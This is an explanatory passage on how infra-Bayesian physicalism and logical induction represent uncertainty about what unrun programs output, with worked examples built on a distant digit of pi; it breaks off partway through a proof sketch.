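# Uncertainty about Computations in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism

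## What it means to be uncertain about a computation

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a mathematical theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. It treats the outputs of programs the agent has not run as unknowns, alongside unknown facts about the physical world, and describes both with sets of possibilities instead of a single probability distribution. The running example in this section is a program P that computes the decimal digits of pi in order, stops at place 10^20, and prints the digit there. The code is short, and a reader can check that it is correct and will eventually stop. If nobody has run it, the reader does not know which digit it prints, even though the code determines that digit.

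Vanessa Kosoy, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Alexander Appel published the theory in late 2021. Kosoy discusses it at length in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). She has since renamed it Formal Computational Realism, though the older name was still in use in April 2025, when Marcus Ogren published *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which explains and extends the theory. The newer name is arguably the better description, since Ogren presents the theory as formalizing the view that a thing exists if the universe carries out a particular computation somewhere.

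### Ignorance that thinking could cure

If a coin is hidden under a cup, thinking harder won't reveal which side is up, because that takes an observation. This is empirical uncertainty. Uncertainty about P is different, because someone with enough paper and time could find the digit in a sealed room. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what a fully specified computation outputs, or about whether a statement is provable, because nobody has done the work. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, calls it deductive uncertainty and notes that Gödel had already remarked on it.

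Uncertainty about computations mixes easily with empirical uncertainty. If a friend runs P on a large machine and reports over the phone that the output is 7, this observation reduces the reader's uncertainty about arithmetic. The remaining doubt is empirical, about whether the machine and the friend are reliable. A theory of agents that use computers needs to represent both kinds of uncertainty and how they depend on each other.

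Ordinary probability theory handles only the coin. Let A be the statement "P prints 7", and let K be everything the reader knows about the case: the rules of arithmetic and the code of P. She is certain of K, so Pr(K) = 1. The axioms imply that a statement is at least as probable as anything that entails it. So:

- If the digit is 7, then K entails A, and Pr(A) ≥ Pr(K) = 1.
- If the digit is not 7, then K entails not-A, so Pr(not-A) = 1 and Pr(A) = 0.

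P stops after finitely many steps and outputs one of the ten digits. The only assignment that satisfies the axioms gives probability 1 to the correct digit and 0 to the other nine, so the natural choice of 1/10 for each digit violates them. The reader cannot tell which digit should get probability 1 without running P.

This is the assumption of logical omniscience. LUCI Lab's *Logic and bounded rationality* describes a logically omniscient agent as "able to recognise every consequence of what they know". Distant digits are just one vivid example. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* points out that a Bayesian could in principle assign probabilities to infinitely many propositions, but argues that we have good reason to think reasoners with bounded capacity cannot update them all exactly at each new piece of evidence.

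A common defense of the axioms is that whoever violates them will accept bets that lose money for certain. When the uncertainty is about a computation, only someone who knows the result can reliably exploit such bets. Suppose the reader will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if P prints 7. If P prints 7, anyone who buys the ticket from her is certain to make 90 cents. If it prints 3, anyone who sells her one is certain to make 10 cents. To know which trade to make, the other person has to have run P. Against people who can compute no more than she can, 10 cents may be a good price. MacFie builds a model of fair bets under deductive uncertainty and connects it to markets whose traders have limited computing resources. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), the best-known modern proposal, uses a related idea. It presents an algorithm that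 assigns probabilities to all the statements of a formal language and refines them over time.

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics, raised this difficulty in 1967 with almost exactly the same example. He pointed out that a person asked to stake money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to obey the theory, even if the computation cost more than the stake. Ian Hacking responded the same year by loosening the axioms so that they bind a person only to the implications that person has worked out. I. J. Good let probabilities change through thought alone, and later called them dynamic probabilities. These proposals allow a person to assign the digit a probability of one in ten. They do not fully settle how a machine with a fixed amount of computation should arrive at its probabilities, or what it should do when it has no basis for any.

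### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Kosoy and Appel started from a different problem, called nonrealizability. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment, gives each a weight, and shifts weight toward the ones that predict well. The usual guarantees for this procedure assume that the true environment is on the list. But a learner with a limited computer can list only environments simple enough for it to compute with, and the real one is usually too complex. Kosoy told AXRP that infra-Bayesianism, the theory of learning on which infra-Bayesian physicalism is based, was built to address this problem. It allows hypotheses that describe only part of the environment. Suppose that every even-numbered reading of some sensor is zero, while the odd-numbered readings come from a process far too complex for the agent to compute. A Bayesian has to assign some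 distribution to the odd readings, and it will probably be wrong. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be the set of all distributions under which the even readings are zero, which the true environment fits whatever the odd readings turn out to be. The agent then plans for the worst member of the set. Averaging over the members would be less pessimistic, but it would give the agent a single distribution again, which would probably be wrong for the same reason as the Bayesian's.

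An agent that is part of the world faces nonrealizability. A complete model of the world would include a complete model of the agent, including the agent's own model of the world. All of this would have to fit in the agent's memory, which is only a small part of the world. In an earlier interview, AXRP (2021), Kosoy treats an agent too big to fit in its own hypothesis space as a special case of nonrealizability. Programs make the problem worse. If a data center somewhere runs P, a full description of the world includes the correct digit on a screen. The agent could list ten hypotheses for one digit and be sure that one was true. For n unrelated programs of the same kind, it would need 10^n hypotheses, which at n = 80 is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

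### Contributions, sets of them, and Murphy

To make the definitions easier to follow, let Q be a program that runs P and then prints 0 if the digit is even and 1 if it is odd.

A contribution on a finite set is a function that gives each element a number between 0 and 1, with a total of at most 1, so it is like a probability distribution that may have some mass missing. For the two possible outputs of Q, assigning 0.3 to output 0 and 0.5 to output 1 gives a contribution with total mass 0.8. The missing 0.2 adds nothing to any expected loss and does not represent a third output. Kosoy and Appel allow missing mass because the theory often has to discard outcomes, such as those in which the agent departs from the policy being evaluated, and it does not rescale the mass that remains.

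An ultradistribution is a set of contributions that meets four conditions. It is closed (it includes its own boundary), it is convex (it includes every mixture of its members), removing mass from a member always gives another member, and at least one member is a full probability distribution. If the last condition is dropped, the set is called an ultracontribution. Suppose the reader trusts only the claim that the chance of a 1 is between 0.4 and 0.7. If we write a contribution as (mass on 0, mass on 1), her ultradistribution contains (0.6, 0.4), (0.3, 0.7), everything on the line between them, and anything obtained by removing mass from these, such as (0.3, 0.5). This is Knightian uncertainty because the set gives no weights to its members. As Ogren says, no contribution in the set is more likely than another.

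The expected loss under an ultradistribution is the largest expected loss that any member gives. Suppose the reader loses 10 on a bet if Q prints 1 and nothing otherwise. The contribution (0.3, 0.5) gives an expected loss of 5, (0.6, 0.4) gives 4, and (0.3, 0.7) gives 7, so the bet's expected loss is 7. The opposite bet, which loses 10 if Q prints 0, has an expected loss of 6, from (0.6, 0.4). No single distribution gives both figures, because it would have to put 0.7 on one output and 0.6 on the other. If the reader had no opinion, her set would contain every contribution on the two outputs, and each bet would have an expected loss of 10. A Bayesian who split her belief evenly between the outputs would have an expected loss of 5 on each bet.

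Infra-Bayesian writers often refer to Murphy, an imagined adversary named after Murphy's law, who sees what the agent has chosen and picks the worst member of the set. Murphy can only pick from the set, so a smaller set means better guarantees. For losses that are never negative, the conditions in the definition don't change the maximum, because a mixture of two members never gives a larger loss than the worse of the two, and removing mass never increases the loss. For intuition, Ogren advises thinking of an arbitrary set of contributions.

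### Computational universes and physical states

To apply this to programs, we need a set of possibilities to be uncertain about. Given a finite list of programs and a finite alphabet of outputs, a computational universe assigns one output to every program on the list, and Γ is the set of all computational universes. If the list contains just P and Q and the alphabet is the ten digits, Γ has 10 × 10 = 100 elements. One of them is true, and the other 99 are counterpossibles, which assign at least one program an output it does not in fact produce.

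Many of the 99 are obviously inconsistent. In one of them P prints 7 and Q prints 0, although Q prints 1 for odd digits. Γ still contains it, because membership doesn't require logical consistency. The agent's beliefs represent what it has worked out about its programs. A reader who knows only how Q depends on P can hold the ultradistribution of all contributions that put their mass on the ten assignments in which Q's output is correct given P's. Once she runs P, she can narrow the ten assignments to one. The framework can therefore represent partial logical knowledge, which lies between knowing nothing about the 100 assignments and the logical omniscience that the probability axioms require.

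A serious application would have a longer list of computations. Ogren's examples include the product of 7 and 9, whether 13,872,901,381 is prime, and the color of one square in Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that evolves by simple fixed rules) after a million steps. The list also has to include the agent's own program, applied to each history of actions and observations that it might encounter, so the agent's future actions are among the outputs it does not yet know.

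The physical side is a second finite set, Φ, whose elements are possible states of the physical world. Φ needs no further structure. For example, it could be the set of all histories of a grid of cells that are each on or off. A 2 × 2 grid over two time steps has 2^8 = 256 such histories. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so one hypothesis can describe the world in terms of atoms and another in terms of tables and screens, but all hypotheses share the same Γ.

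A physicalist hypothesis is an ultradistribution on Γ×Φ, the set of pairs of a computational universe and a physical state. In a minimal useful example, the list contains only Q, which outputs 0 or 1, and Φ describes one computer screen, which is dark, shows 0 or shows 1. Under the hypothesis, somebody tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they run Q and the screen shows the output; otherwise the screen stays dark. The hypothesis does not specify what Q outputs. Its set contains the two distributions in the middle columns below, every mixture of them (the last column gives one), and anything obtained from these by removing mass.

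| Output of Q | Screen | All mass on output 0 | All mass on output 1 | Mixture, weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dark | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0 | shows 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0 | shows 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | dark | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 1 | shows 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | shows 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

Some expected losses are the same under every full distribution in this set. A loss of 10 for a dark screen has expectation 5, and a loss of 10 for a screen that shows the wrong output has expectation 0. A loss of 10 for a screen that shows 1 has an expectation anywhere between 0 and 5, depending on the distribution, and Murphy picks 5. The hypothesis specifies the coin's probabilities and the link between the program and the screen, but leaves the result of the arithmetic entirely open. An agent would hold many hypotheses like this one, with an ordinary Bayesian prior over them, so the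 hypotheses have weights even though the members of a single set do not.

In a second hypothesis, the coin still decides whether the screen lights up, but a lit screen shows 0 or 1 at random, regardless of Q. The screen can look the same as before, and it is dark half the time. But nothing in the physical world now depends on what Q outputs, whereas under the first hypothesis a lit screen settles it. This difference matters a great deal to a physicalist agent, because its loss depends on which computations the universe runs, not on screens as such. The theory applies an operation called the bridge transform to a hypothesis to get beliefs about which facts about computations the physical state settles.

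## The infra-Bayesian view: sets of possible outputs instead of one probability

Both hypotheses about the screen leave the output of Q completely open. An agent will often know more about the output of a program it hasn't run. It may have proved that two programs always give the same output, or seen how often similar programs print a 7. On the infra-Bayesian view, its belief should contain this knowledge and nothing more, and it should pick the action whose worst-case expected loss is smallest. Brittany Gelb calls this the minimax decision rule in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*.

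The main argument for the view is that its guarantees don't depend on guesses about what the agent doesn't know. If the agent's worst expected loss is 5, its expected loss is at most 5 in every computational universe it hasn't excluded, and the true one is among them as long as the agent's reasoning was sound. Logical consequence is similar, in that a statement follows from some axioms if it holds in every model of them. Guesses can also interfere with learning. Kosoy told AXRP that a Bayesian with a wrong distribution for a sensor's odd-numbered readings can fail to learn the regular pattern in the even-numbered ones.

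### From four universes to one

Let N be a program that uses a different formula for pi to compute the same digit as Q, but prints 1 for even and 0 for odd. If the list contains only Q and N, then Γ has four elements, written as (output of Q, output of N): (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1).

An agent that has just received the code may know nothing about either output. Its ultradistribution is then the set of all contributions on the four universes. Next, it proves that both formulas give pi, so N = 1 − Q. The proof might take a few pages of algebra, but it doesn't require computing any distant digits. The result leaves two universes, (0, 1) and (1, 0). The agent then runs Q and sees a 1. Only (1, 0) is left, so the agent knows without running N that N prints 0.

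The two steps protect the agent against different losses. Suppose it loses 10 if the programs print the same thing. Its expected loss is 10 at the start and 0 after the proof. If it instead loses 10 when Q prints 0, its expected loss stays at 10 after the proof, until it runs Q.

Each step is a conjunction with a subset F of Γ. If Θ is the belief and ⊤_F is the set of all contributions that put no mass outside F, the new belief is Θ ∩ ⊤_F. For the proof, F is {(0, 1), (1, 0)}, and for the run of Q it is {(1, 0), (1, 1)}. The order of the steps doesn't affect the final belief. The agent can use the same operation to suppose something it doesn't know, such as that Q prints 0.

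Partial knowledge can be a range of probabilities instead of a list of excluded universes. The reader in the earlier example trusted only that the chance of Q printing 1 was between 0.4 and 0.7. If she now learns that Q does print 1, the conjunction keeps only the contributions that put nothing on output 0. These have the form (0, m), where m is at most 0.7, because the largest one comes from removing the 0.3 from (0.3, 0.7). A loss of 10 on output 1 still has an expected loss of 7, even though she is certain of the output. An ordinary conditional probability would be rescaled to 1, which would make the expected loss 10.

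The missing mass is useful when the agent has several hypotheses. Suppose another hypothesis allowed a chance of at most 0.1 that Q would print 1. After the conjunction, each of its contributions has a total mass of at most 0.1, so it influences the agent's choices much less than the hypothesis with 0.7. Bayes' rule has the same effect before the final rescaling. If a hypothesis ruled out what the agent has learned, only the contribution with zero mass remains. Every action then has an expected loss of 0 under that hypothesis, so the hypothesis no longer affects the choice.

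### Conjunction is not the full update

Infra-Bayesianism also has an update rule, which is more complicated. The reason for the complication is clearest in a coin example from Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Appel and Kosoy, under the names they post with). The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments, and the agent has no weights for them:

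- In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 for naming the other.
- In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

After tails, the agent should say "tails", which raises its earnings in COPY and doesn't lower them in REVERSE HEADS. If it plans to say "tails" after heads as well, its expected earnings are 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so it is guaranteed 0.5. If it plans to say "heads" after heads, it is guaranteed only 0.25, so the better plan is to say "tails" every time.

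Now suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent forgets about the tails branch, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent has no reason to stick to its plan. It must also count the tails branch's contribution, which was 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Answering "tails" then has the better worst case again, 0.5 compared with 0.25. The full update therefore restricts the measures to the branch that occurred, records the expected earnings from the other branch, and then rescales. Applying Bayes' rule separately to each distribution in the set would lose this record.

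Conjunction involves no such record and no rescaling. It is enough for a physicalist agent because, as Kosoy explained on AXRP, the agent chooses a whole policy in advance. The agent compares complete plans, including what each one does in branches that turn out not to happen, so it never has to reconstruct an earlier plan partway through.

### Facts about programs and facts about the world

A physicalist agent also has to combine what it proves with its beliefs about the physical world. The bridge transform starts with pairs of a computational universe and a physical state, and adds to each pair a set of computational universes that the physical state does not rule out. If all the universes in this set give Q the same output, the physical state determines that output, and Q is realized.

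Under one hypothesis, somebody tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, runs Q and displays the output. The list also includes N, and the agent hasn't yet proved anything about it. If the screen shows 1, the universes (1, 0) and (1, 1) remain possible, so Q is realized and N need not be. If the screen is dark, all four universes remain possible. These are the largest sets that the transform allows. It always allows smaller ones too, because a closer look might reveal that the world runs more programs.

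When the agent proves that N = 1 − Q, it can add the fact to its hypothesis and then apply the bridge transform, or apply the transform first and then remove from each attached set the universes that the fact excludes. Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 2.14 establishes that the results are the same. In the example, a screen showing 1 leaves only (1, 0), and a dark screen leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0). N is now realized whenever Q is, though nobody has run N's code. An agent discovers proofs at unpredictable times, so it would be a serious defect if its beliefs about what the universe runs depended on whether it found a proof before or after applying the transform. The proposition also allows the agent to delete the excluded universes from Γ.

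Proposition 2.15 covers programs whose outputs the agent can work out from those of other programs. Since N's output is 1 minus Q's, the agent can take N off the list, apply the bridge transform with only Q, and fill in N's output at the end. The result is the same as with both programs on the list. Ten programs that each print 0 or 1 give 1,024 computational universes, but if the outputs of seven are known functions of the outputs of the other three, the agent needs only eight universes. The hypothesis must already contain these functions. In a sense, arithmetic determines the output of every program that halts, but an agent that hasn't done the arithmetic can't use this to shorten its list.

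Once the agent has added F to its hypothesis, no set that the bridge transform attaches contains a universe outside F. The theory therefore treats F as something the physical world settles, which is odd because F may seem to be just part of the agent's own knowledge. Kosoy and Appel tentatively answer that the agent is part of the physical world, so once it has learned F, its memory is a physical record of F. They suggest that another agent who knew this would have to agree that the world settles F, but they have not proved a general theorem about when agents agree.

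### What the agent's own computer reports

So far, the agent has treated a 1 reported by its computer as proof that Q outputs 1. The formalism expresses this assumption as a relation called C. A destiny is a complete sequence of the agent's actions and observations, up to a fixed time limit. C holds between a destiny and a computational universe if the computer's reports in the destiny match the outputs in the universe. Kosoy and Appel leave open how the agent operates the computer, but in the simplest case one action is a command to run Q and the next observation is the result.

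If the agent runs Q and sees 1, then runs N and sees 0, its destiny is consistent only with (1, 0). If it never uses the computer, its destiny is consistent with all four universes. If it runs Q twice and sees different results, its destiny isn't consistent with any of them. A report from the computer therefore restricts Γ to a subset, just as a proof does.

C applies only to the agent's own computer. A screen in somebody else's office is part of the physical state, and hypotheses can differ on whether it displays Q's output. Kosoy told AXRP that the agent should begin with hypotheses that link programs to the physical world in many different ways, or not at all, and use evidence to narrow them down. The agent can't use evidence this way to learn that its own computer is unreliable. When the theory evaluates a policy, it doesn't require the agent to follow that policy in histories where the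 computer has reported a false output. This lets the agent learn from its computer, but it also means that the theory doesn't address the problem of a faulty or hacked chip.

Some programs never produce a result. Let T be a program that searches for positive whole numbers a and b with a² = 2b², and prints 1 if it finds them. No such numbers exist, because the square root of 2 is irrational, so T runs forever. Every computational universe gives T an output anyway. Kosoy told AXRP that she and Appel worried about this at first and then realized they didn't need to. The agent will never see T's output, so it will stay uncertain about that output, and no observation can prove the agent wrong.

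Under this convention, no single computational universe is strictly the true one, because T has no true output. The agent also can't express "T never halts" as a statement about T's output. But it can add to the list a program that runs T for a million steps, then prints 1 if T has halted and 0 if it hasn't. This program always halts. The convention could still cause trouble if the agent's loss depended on T's output, because Murphy could choose that output freely and no amount of computing would restrict the choice.

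### A bet on the digit

Planning for the worst doesn't have to make an infra-Bayesian agent too timid, because how timid it is depends on what its hypotheses exclude. People can't rule out having a stroke in the next few seconds, but they don't plan their mornings around it. The agent doesn't have to either, because it can have a hypothesis that puts an upper limit on the chance of a stroke.

Suppose a ticket costs 1 and pays 20 if the program P, which prints the distant digit itself, prints 7. The buyer gains 19 if the digit is 7 and loses 1 otherwise, so buying breaks even when the probability of a 7 is 0.05. Refusing the ticket always gives 0. The table shows the worst-case expected gain from buying under several beliefs.

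| Chances of a 7 that the belief allows | Worst expected gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 | −1 | refuse |
| 0.03 to 0.30 | −0.4 | refuse |
| 0.08 to 0.12 | +0.6 | buy |
| Exactly 0.1 | +1 | buy |
| Exactly 1, after running P and seeing 7 | +19 | buy |

To get these figures from the theory's own definition, we have to write the bet with no negative losses. Otherwise Murphy could remove mass from a winning bet and make the gain disappear. Adding 19 to every loss makes them all nonnegative. The loss is then 19 for refusing, and for buying it is 0 if the digit is 7 and 20 if it isn't. If the chance of a 7 is at least 0.08, the worst expected loss from buying is 20 × 0.92 = 18.4, which is 0.6 better than refusing.

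The objection has some force in the second row. At the midpoint of that range, 0.165, the expected gain is 2.3, and many people would take the bet. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses because it considers only the lower end of the range. Its refusal is easier to defend in the first row, where it knows nothing about the digit. It would also refuse a ticket that costs 1 and pays 20 if P prints anything other than 7. But it would buy both tickets if they were offered together, because one of them is sure to pay, so the pair gains 18 whatever the digit is.

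The agent can also be unsure whether the range from 0.08 to 0.12 is right. Suppose it gives weight w to the hypothesis with this range and 1 − w to a hypothesis of total ignorance. Murphy picks the worst case separately within each hypothesis, so the agent's expected gain from buying is 0.6w − (1 − w), or 1.6w − 1. It buys if w is greater than 0.625. Evidence that raises w can therefore lead the agent to buy when it would have refused before, even if neither hypothesis changes.

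A range like 0.08 to 0.12 would more naturally come from experience with other digits than from a proof about this one. A proof would be more likely to exclude some values altogether, for example by showing that the digit is odd. Suppose the agent picks 900 places at random from those it can feasibly compute, and finds a 7 in 90 of them. The standard error is 0.01, so a margin of two standard errors gives exactly this range. To apply the range to place 10^20, the agent also needs a hypothesis under which distant digits behave like nearby ones. The sample doesn't establish that, since place 10^20 had no chance of being picked.

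The agent's prior therefore matters, and Kosoy told AXRP that it should favor simple hypotheses, though she and Appel had not yet written down a specific prior for physicalist agents. She suggested adapting Solomonoff's prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses that shorter programs can generate. In her version, the programs could consult an oracle, a source of answers that they don't compute themselves, and the hypothesis would leave those answers open. Such a prior would probably favor a rule that treats all distant digits alike, because an exception for one place takes extra code.

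Running P can't confirm the range. Whether or not P prints 7, the result is consistent with a chance of about one in ten, and a hypothesis with a range of 0.05 to 0.2 would fit it about as well. Only results from many programs can test the range, because it is a claim about a class of programs to which P belongs. Similarly, any single ticket will probably lose, but an agent that bought one such ticket on each of 1,000 programs could expect to gain at least 600 if the range held for all of them.

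A physicalist agent faces a further difficulty with this belief. In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Ogren requires that if a hypothesis treats a computational universe as consistent with the physical world, it must also allow that universe to be the true one. Let m be the total mass that any one member of the set gives to physical states that leave open P printing 7. Then the set must also have a member that puts all of m on universes where P does print 7. If the chance of a 7 is at most 0.12, m is also at most 0.12. So the agent must believe, with a probability of at least 0.88, that something in the physical world already rules out a 7.

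That is a strange thing to conclude from a sample of other digits. The conclusion follows only when the belief becomes part of a physicalist hypothesis, so an infra-Bayesian agent that has beliefs only about programs can take the bet without it. Knowing only that the digit is odd requires much less of the physical world, which has to settle that the digit is odd but can leave all five odd digits open. Nobody needs to have run P. Ogren similarly argues that agents that want to avoid running a harmful computation can use heuristics to narrow down its possible results without carrying it out in full.

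## The logical induction view: prices for unproved statements

A logical inductor gives the statement "P prints 7" a single number, such as 0.1, where an infra-Bayesian agent might have a range. The number is a price in dollars, like the 10 cents for the ticket on P. Someone who has run P can exploit that price, so requiring that nobody can ever make a certain profit would be too strict. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no trading strategy that a computer can work out quickly makes unlimited profit while risking a limited amount. They proved that an algorithm can meet this condition, called the logical induction criterion, and that many other properties of good reasoning follow from it.

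### The market and its traders

Proved statements reach the market through a deductive process, a program that outputs a finite set of statements D_n on each day n and never withdraws any. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. A day is one step of the algorithm and can involve any amount of computing.

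The market is a program that sets a price p_n(s) between 0 and 1 for every statement s on every day n. A share in s is worth a dollar if s is true and nothing if s is false, so a price of 0.7 corresponds to a probability of 70%.

Each day, a trader submits an order that gives, for each of finitely many statements, the number of shares to buy or sell as a function of the prices up to and including that day's. For example, a trader could order 0.3 − p shares of a statement at price p, which means buying below 0.3 and selling above it. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to write its order on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n. Such a trader can profit without any information about which statements are true. For example, if "s" and "not not s" have different prices, it can buy the cheaper one and sell the other.

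Orders must be continuous, so that a tiny change in a price makes only a small change in the order. To see why, let c be the statement "the price of c today is below 0.5". A share of c is worth a dollar if its price is below 0.5 and nothing otherwise. Without continuity, a trader could buy one share whenever the price was below 0.5 and sell one otherwise, so no price would stop it from trading. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between.

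Some statements stay undecided for a very long time, or forever, so the definition of profit uses worlds instead of actual payouts. A world labels every statement true or false, and it is plausible on day n if it follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in D_n true. Like computational universes, plausible worlds can contain contradictions that nobody has found yet. In each plausible world, a trader's holdings are worth its cash plus a dollar for each share in a statement that is true there. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

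Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 forever, and the proof appears on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day has spent $4.50 by day 9. Its shares are still worthless in some plausible worlds, so its lowest plausible net worth is −$4.50. On day 10, its ten shares are worth $1 each in every plausible world, so it is $5 ahead. It then gains 50 cents a day without limit, so it exploits the market.

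Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "s or t" but neither s nor t. A trader buys ten shares of s at 20 cents and ten of t at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "s or t" is in D_n, every plausible world makes at least one of the two true, so the shares are worth at least $10 in each world. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid only when a proof appeared would price provability, whereas with plausible worlds even an unprovable statement can have a price above zero, and the prices of a statement and its negation can add up to 1.

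### Finding prices that no efficient trader can exploit

It isn't obvious that such a market exists, because there are infinitely many efficient traders and they can all see the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one in four steps.

1. List the traders. The algorithm goes through all pairs of a program and a polynomial, and stops each program when it has used the number of steps that the polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid order by then, it trades nothing that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list.
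2. Cap their losses. The algorithm makes versions of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Each version copies the trader's orders but shrinks any order that could push its losses past the budget in some plausible world. It stops completely once the original trader's losses have reached the budget. A trader that exploits a market has limited losses, so some budget is large enough to leave it unchanged.
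3. Combine them into one trading firm. The version of trader k with budget b gets weight 2^−(k+b), and trader k starts on day k. Adding up b × 2^−(k+b) over all k and b gives 2, so the firm can never lose more than $2. If any version makes unlimited profit, the firm receives a fixed fraction of that profit, and the other versions can cancel at most $2 of it. The firm therefore exploits any market that an efficient trader exploits.
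4. Set prices at which the firm can't gain. Start from any prices, add to each one the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices (or subtract the number it would sell), and cut off the result at 0 and 1. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem there are prices that it leaves unchanged. If the firm still buys a statement at those prices, the price must be 1, and if it still sells, the price must be 0. Neither trade can make money in any world.

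The prices in the fourth step may be irrational, so the algorithm searches through rational prices until it finds some at which the firm gains at most 2^−n dollars on day n in any world. Its total gain over all days is less than a dollar, so the firm doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

For example, suppose only the first two traders on the list trade shares in some statement. At price p, the first orders 0.9 − p shares and the second orders 0.3 − p. If neither is close to any of its budgets, the first trader's total weight is 1/2 and the second's is 1/4. The firm then orders 0.5(0.9 − p) + 0.25(0.3 − p) shares, which is zero at a price of 0.7. If the first trader later loses a dollar on other bets, its one-dollar version stops, its total weight falls to 1/4, and the price drops to 0.6.

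*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) compares this to online learning, in which an algorithm gives more weight to methods that have done well so far. The comparison is good, except that the traders don't have to be forecasters. Many only correct one kind of inconsistency in the prices.

### Patterns that arrive before their proofs

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, explains why the criterion should lead to good reasoning. If an efficient method can find a pattern in logic but the prices never come to reflect it, a trader can use the method to exploit the market.

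If the price of a statement kept moving between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at 0.4 and sell it at 0.6, gaining 20 cents each time while never holding more than one share. The market rules out such unlimited profit at bounded risk, so the price of every statement converges. The limits form an ordinary probability distribution over the ways to label all statements true or false consistently with the axioms. Provable statements have limit 1 and refutable ones have limit 0, so logical omniscience holds in the limit, although the prices on any given day can be incoherent. Statements that the axioms leave open have limits strictly between 0 and 1. For such a statement s, the limit is at least C × 2^−κ(s), where C is a positive constant and κ(s) is roughly the length of the shortest program that writes s out.

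A much simpler algorithm can get provable statements right in the limit, by giving every statement a price of 0 until a proof appears and a price of 1 afterward. Logical inductors do better, by a theorem called provability induction. If an efficient program can write down the theorems s_1, s_2, s_3 and so on one after another, then p_n(s_n) tends to 1, however long the proofs are.

For example, suppose a program R takes a number n, runs for a very long time, and always prints 0, 1 or 2. The axioms can't prove this for all n at once, but for each single n, running R to the end gives a proof. The statement "R(n) prints 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, so its price on day n tends to 1 as n grows, even if the run of R(n) wouldn't finish until day 2^n. The prices can also converge sooner, because the theorem still applies if an efficient program writes down two, or n², of these statements a day.

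The prices also come to fit relations between statements. Let Q_n and N_n be versions of Q and N for the digit at place 10^n, so that exactly one of them prints 1. The sum of the day-n prices of "Q_n prints 1" and "N_n prints 1" then tends to 1 as n grows. If both prices stayed at 0.4, a trader could buy one share of each for 80 cents and be sure of getting a dollar later. The infra-Bayesian agent excluded the universes in which Q and N agree by proving that both formulas give pi. A logical inductor's prices would eventually fit the relation even if nobody found a general proof, as long as each case was provable.

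Because the market prices statements and not only outputs, it can also directly handle programs that never halt. Peano arithmetic proves "T never halts", so the price of that statement tends to 1. Some programs run forever even though the axioms can't prove it. For an efficiently computable sequence of such programs, the price on day n of "program n halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0 for every computable function f, however fast it grows.

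### Why the price of a distant digit tends to one in ten

None of this determines a price for statements about digits that seem random, since some of them are true and others false. For these, Garrabrant and colleagues use a notion of pseudorandomness that depends on the market. It applies to a sequence of statements s_1, s_2, ... that an efficient program can write down, each of which the axioms prove or refute. A selection rule is an efficient procedure that picks infinitely many of these statements, possibly with fractional weights, and may depend continuously on the market's prices. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, under every such rule, the fraction of selected statements that are true tends to p. They prove that the price p_n(s_n) then also tends to p.

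*Logical Induction* summarizes its result for pi by saying that the price of "the nth digit is a 7" tends to 0.1 if late digits are hard to predict. But computers can calculate the nth digit in time polynomial in n, which counts as efficient here. A trader can therefore calculate the digit, and by provability induction the price on day n gets close to 1 when the digit is a 7 and close to 0 when it isn't.

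The paper's formal example uses the digit at place Ack(n, n) instead, where Ack is the Ackermann function. In the usual version of this function, the first three places are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth has too many digits to write out in the observable universe. If no selection rule can do better than chance on these digits, the price on day n of "the digit at place Ack(n, n) is a 7" tends to 0.1.

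Places of the form 10^n, which include P's place at n = 20, are an intermediate case. Every known method of finding such a digit takes time at least roughly proportional to 10^n, so no known efficient trader could calculate it. But selection rules can also use the market's prices, which take far more than polynomial time to compute, so the theorem gives 0.1 only if the prices also contain no information about the digits. This is easier to believe for Ackermann places, because the Ackermann function grows faster than 2^n, 2^(2^n) and every taller tower of fixed height.

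The proof describes a trader that would exploit any other prices. Suppose the price p_n(s_n) is below 0.08 on infinitely many days, although the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency 0.1. The trader follows these rules:

- It buys nothing if the price is 0.09 or more, a full share if the price is 0.08 or less, and a fraction of a share in between, which makes its orders continuous.
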